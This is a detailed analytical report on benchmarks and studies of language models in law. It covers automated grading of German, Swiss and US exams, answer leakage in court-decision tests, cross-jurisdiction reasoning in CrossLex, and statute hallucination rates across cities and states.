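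The rubric helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did, although the solution contained more law. Al Zubaer and colleagues conclude that models need to know how many points each part of the answer is worth. Extra material did not help every model. GPT-5.1's agreement in public law fell from 0.60 with minimal instructions to 0.36 with all the material, while GPT-5.2's rose from 0.36 to 0.87. A good result for one version of a model therefore does not necessarily carry over to the next.

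Three cheaper open models together could nearly match GPT-5 in public law. The median of their grades reached 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the best of the three alone. This matters for universities that cannot send students' answers to an outside company.

### Why the studies disagree

The graders in the three countries had different information. The Swiss panel had a professor's reference answer, and GPT-5 did best on the German cases when it had both a solution and a rubric written for the case. The Polish grader had only general criteria. An earlier German study by Wendlinger and colleagues gave the older models Llama-3 and Mixtral neither a solution nor a rubric, and found almost no agreement on the same criminal-law answers. Even a strong model cannot reliably infer what the local examiner wanted without this information.

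A study of US exams by Cope and colleagues, summarised by Al Zubaer and colleagues, also found closer agreement with human graders when the model had a detailed rubric. On 205 answers from four law school exams, GPT-5's marks correlated with the professors' at up to 0.93 with the rubric and up to 0.80 without guidance. The 0.80 is far above the 0.31 and 0.58 for German answers graded with minimal instructions. This may be because GPT-5 has learned American marking habits better, but the exams and measures also differ.

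Correlation shows whether two graders rank answers alike but doesn't measure whether one is more generous. If a model gave each of the 16 public-law answers exactly two points too many, its correlation with the examiner would be a perfect 1, and kappa would still be about 0.88 because the students' grades are widely spread. Yet every grade would be wrong, and students who earned two or three points would pass.

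GPT-5's grades show a similar gap between overall agreement and accuracy for individual students. In public law, where its kappa was 0.91, it gave exactly the right grade to 29% of answers and missed by two points or more on 33%. In criminal law, it gave exactly the right grade to 12% and missed by two points or more on 58%.

Answer length may also affect grading. The Swiss reference answers average 247 words, the German public-law answers 1,481 and the criminal-law papers 6,573. Longer answers contain more steps where a grader can lose track of the argument, and *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* cites research in which model graders favoured wordy answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro overmarked 39% of the long criminal-law papers by at least two points, but only 17% of the public-law answers. A length bias would produce this pattern, although the criminal case was also harder and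 students had months to work on it. Expert-opinion style is wordy by design, so a grader that rewards length could favour it regardless of the quality of the legal reasoning.

### Agreement with local examiners

Before anyone relies on a model's marks, at least two examiners from the jurisdiction should independently mark a sample of the same kind of answers. The model should agree with each of them about as well as they agree with each other. Besides kappa, the results should include the average over- or undermarking, the share of grades within one point of the examiners', and the number of answers the model wrongly passes or fails.

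The sample has to be larger than 16. If a grader makes no pass/fail errors on 16 answers, its true error rate could still be as high as 17%, at a 95% confidence level. About 60 answers graded without error would lower that limit to 5%. The answers should also come from several cases, because each of the German datasets covers only one, and a grader that does well on a case about pigeons may do badly on one about insolvency.

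A few planted answers would test for the biases. One could be a good answer padded with empty sentences, which should earn no extra marks. Another could state German law correctly but in American form, to check whether the grader treats style as the local examiners do. The most important would be a fluent answer that applies the wrong law, such as the common-law rule on part payment to a German debt. A grader that passes this answer cannot detect the error that a US-trained model is most likely to make.

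Ranking models requires less accurate scores than grading students, since a grader that gives everyone two points too many still puts them in the right order. The examiners then need to confirm the order of the leading models, because GPT-4o and the other two Swiss graders disagreed on it. Good agreement on exams would not justify using the grader on legal advice, because Han and colleagues found automatic grading weaker on real cases.

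## Tests built from court decisions

Court decisions record real disputes in the local language, whereas exam questions describe invented facts and each need someone to write an answer key. Researchers who use court decisions can often skip that step, because national registries publish them along with details such as the type of court, the form of the decision, the subject and the outcome. A researcher can take one of these details as the correct answer and ask a model to supply it.

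*Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) draws on a collection of 165 million court decisions to build tests for five civil-law countries: France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. Ovcharov left out the US and the UK because their data lacked suitable labels, and Germany because its case-subject field was empty. Tests of this kind therefore cover countries with well-labelled court records, including several that American benchmarks omit.

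Four of the five tasks are to identify the type of court (in Lithuania, the type of case), the form of the decision, its subject area and the statutory provisions it cites. The fifth is to predict the outcome from the facts. No registry has the data for all five, so the benchmark consists of 15 tests, each covering one task in one country. The same task can involve different legal work in different countries. For "judgment form", the Dutch test separates court decisions from advisory opinions, while the Czech test mainly separates the Constitutional Court's rulings on the merits from its procedural resolutions.

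### When the judgment contains the answer

Label leakage occurs when the text given to a model contains the correct answer or makes it easy to infer. For example, a judgment of France's Cour de cassation opens with the words "Cour de cassation", and a Polish judgment carries the heading *WYROK* ("judgment"). A model asked to name the court or the form of the decision can copy the answer from the text.

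Leakage also affects tests that look more demanding, including some based on common-law cases. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of the UK Employment Tribunal, gives the example of a statement of facts which mentions that the claim "was struck out". *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) found that some case descriptions in an Indian dataset and one from the European Court of Human Rights gave the number of the statute that models had to predict. The researchers replaced every digit, which removes the leak but also the dates and amounts that may matter legally.

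Ovcharov measured the leakage in the registry data with a keyword scan that uses no model. It searches the first 1,500 characters of a decision for the possible answers and returns the longest one it finds. If it finds none, it returns the most common answer. The table shows the six tests in which the scan beat always guessing the most common answer. It also gives the range of scores for nine models on the original text and with the answer words hidden.

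| Test | Most common answer | Keyword scan | Models, original text | Models, words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch judgment form | 50% | 96.5% | 99–100% | 52–100% |
| French court type | 33% | 83.9% | 99–100% | 92–100% |
| Polish judgment form | 33% | 66.5% | 67–74% | 57–71% |
| Czech judgment form | 50% | 56.3% | 58–96% | 45–91% |
| Lithuanian case type | 25% | 48.8% | 73–99% | 50–96% |
| French judgment form | 21% | 45.0% | 54–78% | 31–75% |

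These percentages are hard to compare because the tests have different numbers of possible answers. Ovcharov therefore also reports Cohen's kappa, the simpler relative of the weighted kappa used for the German exam grades. It treats all wrong answers alike and measures how far accuracy exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

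The Dutch test has two equally common answers, so chance gives 50%, and the scan's kappa is (0.965 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.93. On French court type, which has three equally common answers, the scan's kappa is 0.76. A respectable-looking score can also have a low kappa. In the Lithuanian subject-area test, 59% of the decisions are criminal, so a program that always answered "criminal" would score 59% but have a kappa of zero.

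Some of the leakage comes from outside the judgments. Every Lithuanian document had a header from the court website giving the case type and subject. After Ovcharov removed the header, the scan's accuracy on case type fell from 75% to 49%.

### Hiding the answer words

The scan shows that the answer is available, but a model may not be using it. Ovcharov therefore ran a masked control, asking the same model about the same decisions after replacing the answer words with a neutral marker. The masking removed an average of six to ten words per decision, including grammatical variants, and the scan then did no better than always guessing the same answer.

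Accuracy dropped significantly in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and test. The largest loss was in the Dutch test, where Qwen3-32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, barely better than random guessing. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed within one percentage point of its original score in five tests and lost 4.2 points in the Czech one.

A high score on the scan does not prove that a model depends on the printed answer. The scan got 84% of French court types right, yet the median model lost only 1.1 points when the names were masked. On Polish judgment form, the models barely beat the scan, so they at first seemed to be only copying. After masking, the scan dropped to 33%, while every model stayed at or above 57%. The difficulty of distinguishing a judgment from a judgment with written reasons seems to be what limits scores on this task.

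Leakage also changes which model looks best. Mistral Large 3 led on Lithuanian case type with 98.6%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 with 94.8%. With the words masked, Claude scored 95.7% and Mistral 88.6%. Among the nine models in the Dutch test, the gap between best and worst grew from 0.6 points to 47.6 after masking. But in the tests that never leaked, no model beat all the others, so the masked results do not make Claude the best choice for every task. Ovcharov tested no GPT or Gemini models.

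A masked score is still only an upper limit on how much legal understanding a test measures. Every advisory opinion in the Dutch test comes from the Procurator General's office at the Dutch supreme court. Masking left the office's name in the text, so the models that still scored well could use it. They were recognising which institution wrote the document, which is useful for sorting files but very different from applying the Dutch civil code.

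Predicting outcomes is closer to legal reasoning, and the models were much worse at it. Ovcharov gave them the facts section of French decisions without the ruling and asked them to choose from seven outcomes. Claude Sonnet 5 did best with 44.2%, while three of the nine models scored below the 32% they would have got by giving the same answer every time. But about 93% of the decisions come from the Cour de cassation, which reviews how lower courts applied the law and does not decide the facts again. Its decision depends on the legal errors that the appellant alleges, and the facts section may contain little information about them.

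Since the decisions are public, a model might also have memorized them in training. Two models, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick, have published training cutoffs that fall before 2025, so they could not have seen any decision from that year or later. They scored 2.4 and 2.1 points lower on those decisions than on ones from before 2024. The other models, including newer ones that may have seen more of the recent decisions, showed similar declines of 0.3 to 3.0 points. Memorization therefore probably explains little of the scores.

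### Bad labels and a bad scorer

Registry staff categorize decisions for administrative purposes, and their categories can be unsuitable as the correct answers in a test. The French registry files some decisions under *autre* ("other"). In the judgment-form test, 112 of these are Cour de cassation decisions that are in substance ordinary judgments (*arrêts*). The models were marked correct on at most 2.4% of the "other" decisions, since they usually answered *arrêt* instead. Without that category, which makes up 21% of the test, their accuracy ranges from 69% to 98%.

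The scoring program can also be wrong. In earlier versions of *Multi-Legal-Bench*, the answer list contained Czech words without accents, such as *usneseni* for a procedural resolution. The program treated accented and unaccented letters as different, so it marked models wrong for writing the correct Czech *usnesení*, as five of the original seven did. Reported scores on Czech judgment form ranged from 0.3% to 74.8%, and the corrected scores for those models range from 69.8% to 93.1%.

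The error produced several false findings, which Ovcharov has retracted. One was that models could not understand Czech labels without worked examples. Three examples lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on average, rather than raising it by 35.8 as first reported. Llama 3.3 was the most accurate of the original seven models on the Czech test, not Nemotron Super 3, which had appeared to lead clearly. The corrected version of the benchmark is the one to cite, because the first presents a spelling problem as the models' weakness in Czech law.

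Formatting still affects some of the corrected scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more than one line for 370 of the 666 Czech decisions, but the scorer reads only the first line. Formatting affects scores for listing the cited provisions even more. Without examples, seven models scored between 0.4 and 1.6 out of 100 on Czech decisions. With three examples, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 1.4 to 49.6. Three examples cannot teach a model much Czech law, so most of that gain probably came from learning the registry's format for references.

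### From exam questions to Chinese cases

Naming a court or a type of document requires little legal argument. In *LegalScope*, Han and colleagues used judgments to test legal argument directly, and asked whether models that do well on exams also do well on cases.

The exam part has 861 questions, most of them American and the rest Chinese, British and Australian. The case part is entirely Chinese. Practising lawyers reviewed 56 judgments, from which the researchers drew 138 legal issues. They wrote two prompts for each issue, one for defending the court's treatment of it and one for attacking it, for a total of 276. Because each prompt assigns a side, guessing the outcome doesn't help the model. The prompts leave out the authorities that the court cited, and the model has to supply its own without searching.

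In one medical malpractice case, the court refused to order a new expert appraisal. A model defending the refusal should explain that Chinese evidence rules require more than dissatisfaction with the first appraisal, such as a serious procedural violation. Qwen3-235B cited suitable authority but also claimed, without support in the prompt, that the appraiser had reviewed all the outpatient records and electrocardiograms. The answer received 4 out of 4 for the relevance of its citations, 3 for its argument and 1 for keeping to the instructions and the facts.

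Models with higher exam scores tended to have higher case scores. Across 28 models, including different settings of the same model, the correlation between the two scores was 0.817. A straight line that predicts case scores from exam scores accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in case scores among these models (r² ≈ 0.67).

The remaining third is large enough to matter to a buyer. Calculations from the published scores show that the line typically misses a model's case score by about 7 points, and half of the models scored between 70 and 78 on the cases. So the exam can distinguish a weak model from a strong one but can't reliably rank the models in the middle.

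The correlation also depends heavily on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored far below the rest, with 45.6 on the exams and 31.6 on the cases. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.72 and r² to 0.52. Even with all 28 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.93.

The American questions predicted scores on the Chinese cases about as well as the Chinese questions did, with correlations of 0.820 and 0.788 and confidence intervals that overlap almost completely. This supports using a US exam as a rough screen but does not show that American and Chinese exams are interchangeable. The American set is more than six times as large, so its scores are more precise.

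A high correlation also doesn't show that any model is good at Chinese law, since it doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Because all the cases come from one country, the study doesn't show how well exam scores predict performance on German or Brazilian cases.

### Lawyers and the automatic grader

GPT-5.5 marked the answers in both parts of *LegalScope*, and Han and colleagues compared its marks with human marks. The correlation was 0.910 on exam answers but only 0.312 on case answers, where the human mark was the average of two Chinese lawyers' marks. Exam answers came with a reference solution, as in the Zurich essay tests, while a case can support several good arguments.

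The lawyers also disagreed with each other, with a weighted kappa of 0.68 for the relevance of citations and 0.56 for both of the other criteria. But their average marks for each model correlated at 0.84, compared with 0.70 between the lawyers and GPT-5.5. Disagreement among lawyers therefore explains some of the grader's difficulty but probably not all of it.

The choice of marker can reverse a ranking. On the ten prompts that the lawyers marked, GPT-5.5 gave GPT-5.4 Mini 91.7 and Gemini 3 Flash 70.8, while the lawyers gave them 76.7 and 82.5. GPT-5.5 may favour the style of its own model family, even without seeing the models' names. It also marked some Qwen models more generously than the lawyers did, though. The published human marks for exams and cases give an exam-to-case correlation of about 0.70, or 0.56 without Llama-3.1-8B, but these figures are imprecise because there were only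 ten case prompts.

The average scores were 72.6 on exams and 73.0 on cases, but this does not mean that the two were equally hard, because the researchers adjusted the case rubric twice. The first version gave an average of 77.3, and a stricter one gave 58.0. They then settled on a version that brought the automatic marks closer to a lawyer's.

Models seemed worse at choosing authorities than at arguing from them. GPT-5.5 gave them an average of 66.9 for the relevance of their citations and 72.6 for the validity of their arguments, and citations scored lower in all seven areas of law. The lawyers' marks showed a similar gap of 5.1 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.9 to 11.1, so the gap could be due to chance. The Taiwanese results were similar, with models predicting verdicts fairly well but struggling to cite the exact articles, and basing even a plausible argument on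 the wrong article is a serious fault in a civil-law system.

### Extracting facts from judgments

Lawyers and researchers also use AI to extract information from large numbers of judgments into tables. The answers are supposed to be in the text, which would count as leakage in a test of prediction. *LEGEX*, a benchmark presented at ICML in 2026, tests this kind of extraction on 1,320 judgments in private disputes from 19 jurisdictions. Experts recorded details such as the amount in dispute, who had to pay costs, the number of parties and their industries.

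The core of the benchmark is eight jurisdictions with at least 100 judgments each. The dataset's Hugging Face page lists them as Brazil, Georgia (the country), Germany, Singapore, Switzerland, Taiwan, the UK and the US. They include both common-law and civil-law systems, and the same table works for all of them because a claim for money involves an amount and a losing party almost everywhere.

Some entries require more than copying. In an Armenian dispute between two construction companies over about 100 million drams, the expert recorded that the claimant lost 5.75% of its claim. To produce such a figure, a system has to find the amounts claimed and awarded, then compare them.

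*LEGEX* tested Harvey Review Tables, a commercial product for lawyers, and two other systems based on language models. Each recovered only about half of the values that the experts had filled in. The benchmark separately counts false fills, where a system enters a value although the expert left the entry blank. The systems' false-fill rates differed by a factor of nearly two, despite their similar recovery rates. This difference may matter more to a lawyer than the missing values, because an invented costs order looks like any other number in the table, while a blank entry prompts someone to check the judgment.

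The judgments come from the highest civil courts, which often deal with a narrow point of law after lower courts have settled the amounts. Results might be better on trial judgments that state the award plainly, or worse on long ones with many claims. The overall figures also do not show whether the systems read German judgments less accurately than American ones.

### Advice before there is a judgment

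A dismissed worker whose employer offers €8,000 to settle must decide whether to accept. The decision depends on the chance of winning, the likely award, the cost and length of a lawsuit, and whether the employer will be able to pay. Tests of who won, or which provisions the court cited, cover only part of this. *LegalScope* comes closer by requiring arguments for both sides, but it does not require a judgment about which side is likely to win or advice on what the client should do.

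A lawyer also starts with less orderly information than a judgment provides. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* notes that the description of a case that has not yet reached court contains only facts, without the section numbers found in a judgment. In a judgment, the judge has also already decided which facts matter and which witnesses to believe. A lawyer must ask the client for missing documents and notice deadlines the client has not mentioned. The *LegalScope* prompts are edited summaries and do not test this work. Han and colleagues say that a high score does not establish that a model is competent to advise clients.

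Published decisions also leave out most disputes that are settled or never taken to court. These may include the clearest cases, where both sides can see who would win, and small claims that cost too much to pursue. A model's accuracy on published judgments is therefore an unreliable estimate of its accuracy on the questions people bring to a lawyer, even within the same country.

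## The same facts judged under different laws

Scores on different countries' exams are hard to compare, but an experiment can remove some of the difficulties by giving a model the same facts several times and changing only the jurisdiction. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, August 2026) did this for China, California and Germany. The best models answered almost every question about a single jurisdiction correctly, but GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed more than half of the questions that required matching conclusions to all three jurisdictions.

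The published scores suggest that many of those failures had little to do with law. Experiments limited to the common law also found large gaps between jurisdictions. A low score on German law therefore would not prove that models struggle with the civil-law tradition, because they may have been trained on less German law.

### One purchase under three laws

A 16-year-old buys a paid online membership without asking a parent. Under California law, the minor can cancel the contract. Under Chinese law, its validity may depend on whether the guardian ratifies it. German law requires the legal representative, usually a parent, to consent beforehand or approve afterwards. If nobody does anything, the contract stands under California law but has no effect under German law.

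The CrossLex benchmark turns facts like these into three kinds of question:

- A single-jurisdiction question names one place, such as Germany, and asks for the correct conclusion there.
- A joint question offers several options, each containing a conclusion for all three places, and only one option is right throughout.
- A matching question supplies a pool of conclusions, from which the model assigns one to China, one to California and one to Germany.

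Yang and colleagues chose 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law, using functional comparison to find problems that all three systems address. They wrote seven variations of the facts for each issue, 385 in all, and built 6,149 questions from them. A language model, Qwen-3.6-Plus, drafted the questions and the wrong options. Some wrong options reverse the correct result, and others apply one jurisdiction's rule in another, for example by letting a German minor cancel the contract as a Californian minor could. The team removed questions containing terms that gave away a jurisdiction, and two legally trained reviewers checked every question that passed an automatic filter.

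### Scoring a conclusion together with its sources

A model also has to cite the law behind its conclusion. CrossLex compares the citations with those in the answer key, using F1, the combination of precision and recall that Cao and colleagues used for the Japanese bar exam. A measure called Grounded Joint then gives credit for citations only if the conclusion is right:

Grounded Joint = average over all questions of (1 if the conclusion is right, 0 if it is wrong) × citation F1

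Suppose the key for the German version of the online purchase lists sections 107 and 108 of the civil code, which cover the parents' consent and their later approval. A model chooses the right conclusion but cites sections 107 and 110. One of its two citations is in the key, so precision is 0.5, and it cites one of the key's two sections, so recall is also 0.5. F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and the answer scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. With a wrong conclusion and the same citations, it would score 0 × 0.5 = 0.

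The example also shows a weakness in the measure. Section 110 makes a contract valid if the minor pays with money that the parents provided for that purpose or to spend freely. A German lawyer might well cite it for an online purchase, but if the key omits it, a model that cites it loses as many points as one that invents a section.

### High scores for conclusions, low scores for citations

The table shows results for seven of the 17 models, without retrieval. All figures are out of 100.

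| Model | Single jurisdiction | Joint | Matching all three | Citation F1, single | Citation F1, matching | Grounded Joint, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 60.0 | 18.7 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 46.1 | 24.4 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 60.6 | 48.2 | 47.8 |
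| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 50.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 52.2 | 25.8 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 89.2 | 12.1 | 50.3 | 18.7 | 23.4 |

The single-jurisdiction percentages fit a test of 77 questions per jurisdiction, or 231 in all. If that is the test's size, GPT-5.6 missed one question and Claude missed four, which is too few errors to rank the two models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the right conclusion every time on these questions, but its citations had an F1 score of only 46.1. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, had the highest citation score of all 17 models, at 67.9. The scores do not show how often a model invented a source, because omitting sections or citing extra ones also lowers F1. A lawyer would still have to check the sources, even for a model whose conclusions are nearly perfect.

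### Questions that three models had already agreed on

GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered every question before the human reviewers saw it. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if the three models agreed on the answer and their citations matched the expected sources. This filter removes badly written questions, but also difficult ones.

Suppose there are 100 draft questions, 70 easy and 30 hard. Every strong model gets the easy ones right and has an even chance on each hard one. If their errors are independent, three such models will all be right on only one hard question in eight, so keeping only the questions all three get right leaves the 70 easy ones and about four hard ones. A new model of the same strength would score 85% on the original 100 questions but about 97% on the remaining 74.

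The near-perfect scores therefore show that the leading models agree on questions their predecessors agreed on, but they are weak evidence that the models know 98% or more of the law in these fields. The filter could also hide a gap between the traditions. If models often got a German rule wrong because they confused it with an American one, the three models would tend to disagree on it or fail to cite the expected sources, and the filter would remove the question.

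### Testing the "binding gap"

Yang and colleagues attribute the low matching scores to a "binding gap", meaning that models can identify plausible conclusions from the facts but fail to match each one to the right legal system. GPT-5.6, which scored 98.1% on joint questions but only 43.7% on matching ones, looks like an example.

The scores fall partly because the joint questions are easier than they look. Qwen3-8B answered 94.8% of single-jurisdiction questions correctly for China, 89.6% for California and 57.1% for Germany. If it had to work out the three conclusions separately, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right about 49% of the time (0.948 × 0.896 × 0.571), but it scored 89.2% on the joint questions. A model that knows only the Chinese rule can discard every option that is wrong about China, and may have few left. It can eliminate far fewer options this way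 on matching questions, so it could score lower on them without confusing the jurisdictions.

When GPT-5.6 failed a matching question, it got an average of 2.75 of the three assignments wrong, compared with 1.33 for Claude. These averages are calculated from the scores for each jurisdiction. GPT-5.6 was right about China 47.6% of the time, California 46.6% and Germany 50.7%, so it made 52.4 + 53.4 + 49.3 = 155.1 wrong assignments per 100 questions. It failed 56.3 of every 100 questions, and 155.1 / 56.3 = 2.75. The same calculation for Claude is (8.2 + 4.7 + 4.5) / 13.1 = 1.33.

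An average of 2.75 errors is higher than random shuffling would produce. There are five ways to shuffle three different conclusions wrongly among three places. Three of them swap two conclusions and leave one correct, and the other two move all three, for an average of 2.4 errors. GPT-5.6 got all three wrong in at least three-quarters of its failures, although it had made almost no errors when asked about each place separately.

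GPT-5.6's citations were also much worse on the matching questions it failed. Because Grounded Joint counts citations only for correct conclusions, subtracting it from the overall citation score leaves the contribution of the failed questions. For GPT-5.6, this is 18.7 − 16.0 = 2.7 points. It failed 56.3% of the matching questions, so its average citation F1 on them was about 5. This calculation, which the table gives for five models, assumes that the overall citation score is a simple average over questions.

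| Model | Matching questions failed | Wrong assignments per failed question | Citation F1 when right | Citation F1 when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 56.3% | 2.75 | 37 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 2.81 | 53 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.1% | 1.33 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 28.2% | 1.28 | 48 | 48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.3% | 1.38 | 51 | 48 |

A model that knew the three rules but mixed up the countries should still cite many of the right provisions. Claude, Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 did so, with citations almost as good on failed questions as on correct ones. GPT-5.6 and Gemini lost nearly all credit on the questions they failed, including credit for citations. This would happen if many of their answers were empty, cut short or in a format the scoring program could not read.

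Two other details suggest that unreadable answers affected some scores. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had to agree on every matching question before it entered the benchmark, so it would be strange if their direct successors could not answer most of them. Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, averages 60.3% across its three single-jurisdiction scores, but its overall score on the same questions is 46.2%. This gap would appear if the scorer left unreadable answers out of the single-jurisdiction scores but counted them as wrong in the overall score.

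The 43.7% could reflect a formatting failure or a misunderstanding of the task, and only GPT-5.6's raw answers could settle which. Formatting errors have produced false findings before, as when a scorer marked correct Czech words wrong because of their accents. Until someone checks the answers, the 43.7% is poor evidence that GPT-5.6 confuses legal systems.

The other models' failures look more like legal mistakes, though not necessarily confusion between countries. A model that swaps two countries' conclusions gets both wrong, but in at least two-thirds of Claude's failures only one conclusion was wrong. In those cases, Claude may have used one country's conclusion for a second country as well, which would be jurisdiction confusion, or chosen an option that is not correct for any of the countries. Counting which wrong options Claude chose would distinguish these errors.

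### What retrieval added

Yang and colleagues also tested whether models did better when given legal texts. Their system identified the jurisdiction, then searched its laws with BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. The texts improved the conclusions in some settings, but Grounded Joint rose only a little. Yang and colleagues conclude that retrieval alone is not enough, because a model must still connect each text with the right jurisdiction's conclusion.

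The small gain may also reflect the search method. A question about a teenager's online membership shares few words with a code section on the legal capacity of minors, so a word-based search can easily miss it. Hariri and Ho (2025) found larger gains on US state law in *AI for Statutory Simplification*. They turned the US Department of Labor's comparison of state unemployment insurance laws into about 3,700 questions and tested five older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Retrieval raised F1 by 0.18, but the best system reached an F1 of only about 0.67.

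Some of the remaining errors came from misreading the text rather than failing to find it. Colorado and the federal government define an employer in nearly the same words, as someone who employed a person on 20 days, each in a different week. Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly gave the threshold as 20 days for Colorado but incorrectly gave it as 20 weeks for the federal statute.

STARA, a search system designed around the structure of statutes, did better on questions from the same benchmark. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that it reached 83% accuracy, beating the commercial tools Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI. When the researchers checked its apparent errors against the state codes, they found that many were valid provisions the Department of Labor had missed. Counting these as correct raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. If experienced government lawyers leave provisions out of an answer key, the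 CrossLex keys probably have gaps too, which may explain some of the low citation scores.

Further training improved CrossLex citations much more than retrieval did. Small models trained on 70% of the benchmark performed nearly as well as much larger ones, and sometimes better. However, when Yang and colleagues divided the questions between training and testing, they kept questions about the same set of facts together, but not variations of the same issue. The seven variations of the online purchase, for example, could appear in both training and testing. Because most variations of an issue have the same legal result, a model could score well by memorising the provisions listed for 55 issues, without getting better at finding the law for a new issue.

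### Los Angeles, London and Sydney

CrossLex compares one common-law jurisdiction with two civil-law ones, so a difference between them may not be due to the tradition. Comparing jurisdictions within the common law helps to separate the effect of tradition from other causes. In 2025, Curran and colleagues published such a comparison of Los Angeles, London and Sydney, which also share a language.

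The researchers took 100 problems from posts on Reddit's legal advice forum and rewrote each as a short scenario without local terms such as "DMV". The problems were split equally among housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. In one, a tenant had waited 45 days for the return of a deposit. The researchers set every scenario in each of the three cities and gave each version to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using the models available in late 2024. This produced 900 answers.

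Each model had to identify and summarise an applicable law. Two lawyers checked the summaries against the provisions. A summary counted as a minor hallucination if it was mostly right but, for instance, cited the wrong subsection, and as a major one if its substance was wrong.

| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination | Different laws cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 37 |
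| London | 55% | 37% | 78 |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 62 |

Major errors were nearly twice as common in Sydney as in Los Angeles, a larger gap than in the overall error rates. Across the three models combined, error rates differed by city to a statistically significant degree. The models invented a whole statute in only 0.5% of answers. When they got a statute wrong, they usually named a real law but cited a provision that did not exist or misdescribed the law's contents.

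An answer that no law applied did not count as a hallucination, and Gemini gave 75 of the 86 answers of this kind. Leaving these answers out raises the hallucination rates to about 50%, 61% and 68% but does not change the order of the cities.

Almost nine in ten answers cited a statute, code or regulation, and only 1.4% cited a court decision. The experiment therefore measured knowledge of written rules, which civil-law lawyers rely on most. It found large gaps within the common law.

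Curran and colleagues suggest that the models may have been trained on more text about California law, because California has about 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million. They did not test this and could not inspect the training data. Population alone does not fit the results well, since England and Wales has far more people than California but a higher error rate. The amount of legal text online might fit better. The forum's mainly American users may also have given Los Angeles an advantage, because American websites discuss the problems that Americans post about.

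Another possible explanation is how the law is organised. Four California codes account for more than half of the laws cited for Los Angeles, while answers for London drew on many separate acts. But answers for Sydney cited fewer different laws than answers for London and had more errors, so this cannot fully explain the order of the cities.

Differences within Sydney support the training-data explanation. Australia's Fair Work Act applies nationwide, and 39% of the answers that cited it contained a hallucination. The Residential Tenancies Act applies only in New South Wales, and all 32 answers that cited it contained one. Some of this comes from the difference in subject, since answers about housing had more errors than answers about employment in every city. But housing answers were only 12 percentage points worse in Los Angeles, compared with 37 in Sydney.

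The researchers asked each question ten times and assessed the most frequent response. That response was less likely to contain a hallucination the more often the model repeated it.

### The right number for another state

Newer models also make errors that vary within one country. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 153 questions about Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The questions covered three income limits in each of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. For each limit, only the jurisdiction changed between questions. The models had no search tools and used little or no reasoning.

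GPT answered 25 of the 153 questions with another state's current figure, giving the same figure in two separate runs, and Claude did so on 10. For infants in New Mexico, for example, GPT gave New York's limit of 405% of the federal poverty level. Every state in the comparison takes part in the same federal programme, so a difference in legal tradition is unlikely to be the cause.

A wrong answer can match another state's law even if the model didn't confuse the two states. Claude answered 41% for parents in Oklahoma, which is Iowa's current limit but was also Oklahoma's limit in 2018. Feng therefore checked each state's earlier figures and alternative ways of stating them before attributing an error to confusion with another state. Counting every wrong answer that matched some other state would have raised the totals to 47 for GPT and 37 for Claude.

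A wrong answer about German law that matches a rule in California may come from an older version of the German code. Evaluators need to check the history of the German rule before they count the error as American influence.

### Common, rare and invented rules

The models in the Medicaid and Reddit experiments had to remember the law. In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember* (2026), Doyle and Tucker instead put the rule in the prompt. They chose three areas in which US states disagree: damages, hearsay (the use of out-of-court statements as evidence) and noncompete agreements. For each area, they wrote 8 to 12 short sets of facts. A model had to apply the majority rule, a minority rule or one the researchers had invented, and the correct result changed with the rule.

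Most U.S. states enforce reasonable noncompete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor after leaving a job, but California voids nearly all of them. If a prompt supplies a rule like California's, a model that reads it carefully should reject even a reasonable agreement, while one relying on familiar patterns may assess whether the agreement is reasonable.

Doyle and Tucker found that models did best on majority rules, worse on invented ones and worst on minority rules, so models don't seem to apply all clearly stated rules equally well. They suggest that the more common rule interferes with the rarer one. Unfamiliarity alone wouldn't explain the results, because models would then have done worst on the invented rules, which no state uses.

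Research on language models in general describes a similar effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, found that common knowledge tends to suppress related but rarer knowledge. The rate of resulting errors, R, followed a logarithmic rule:

R = α × log(P / P₀)

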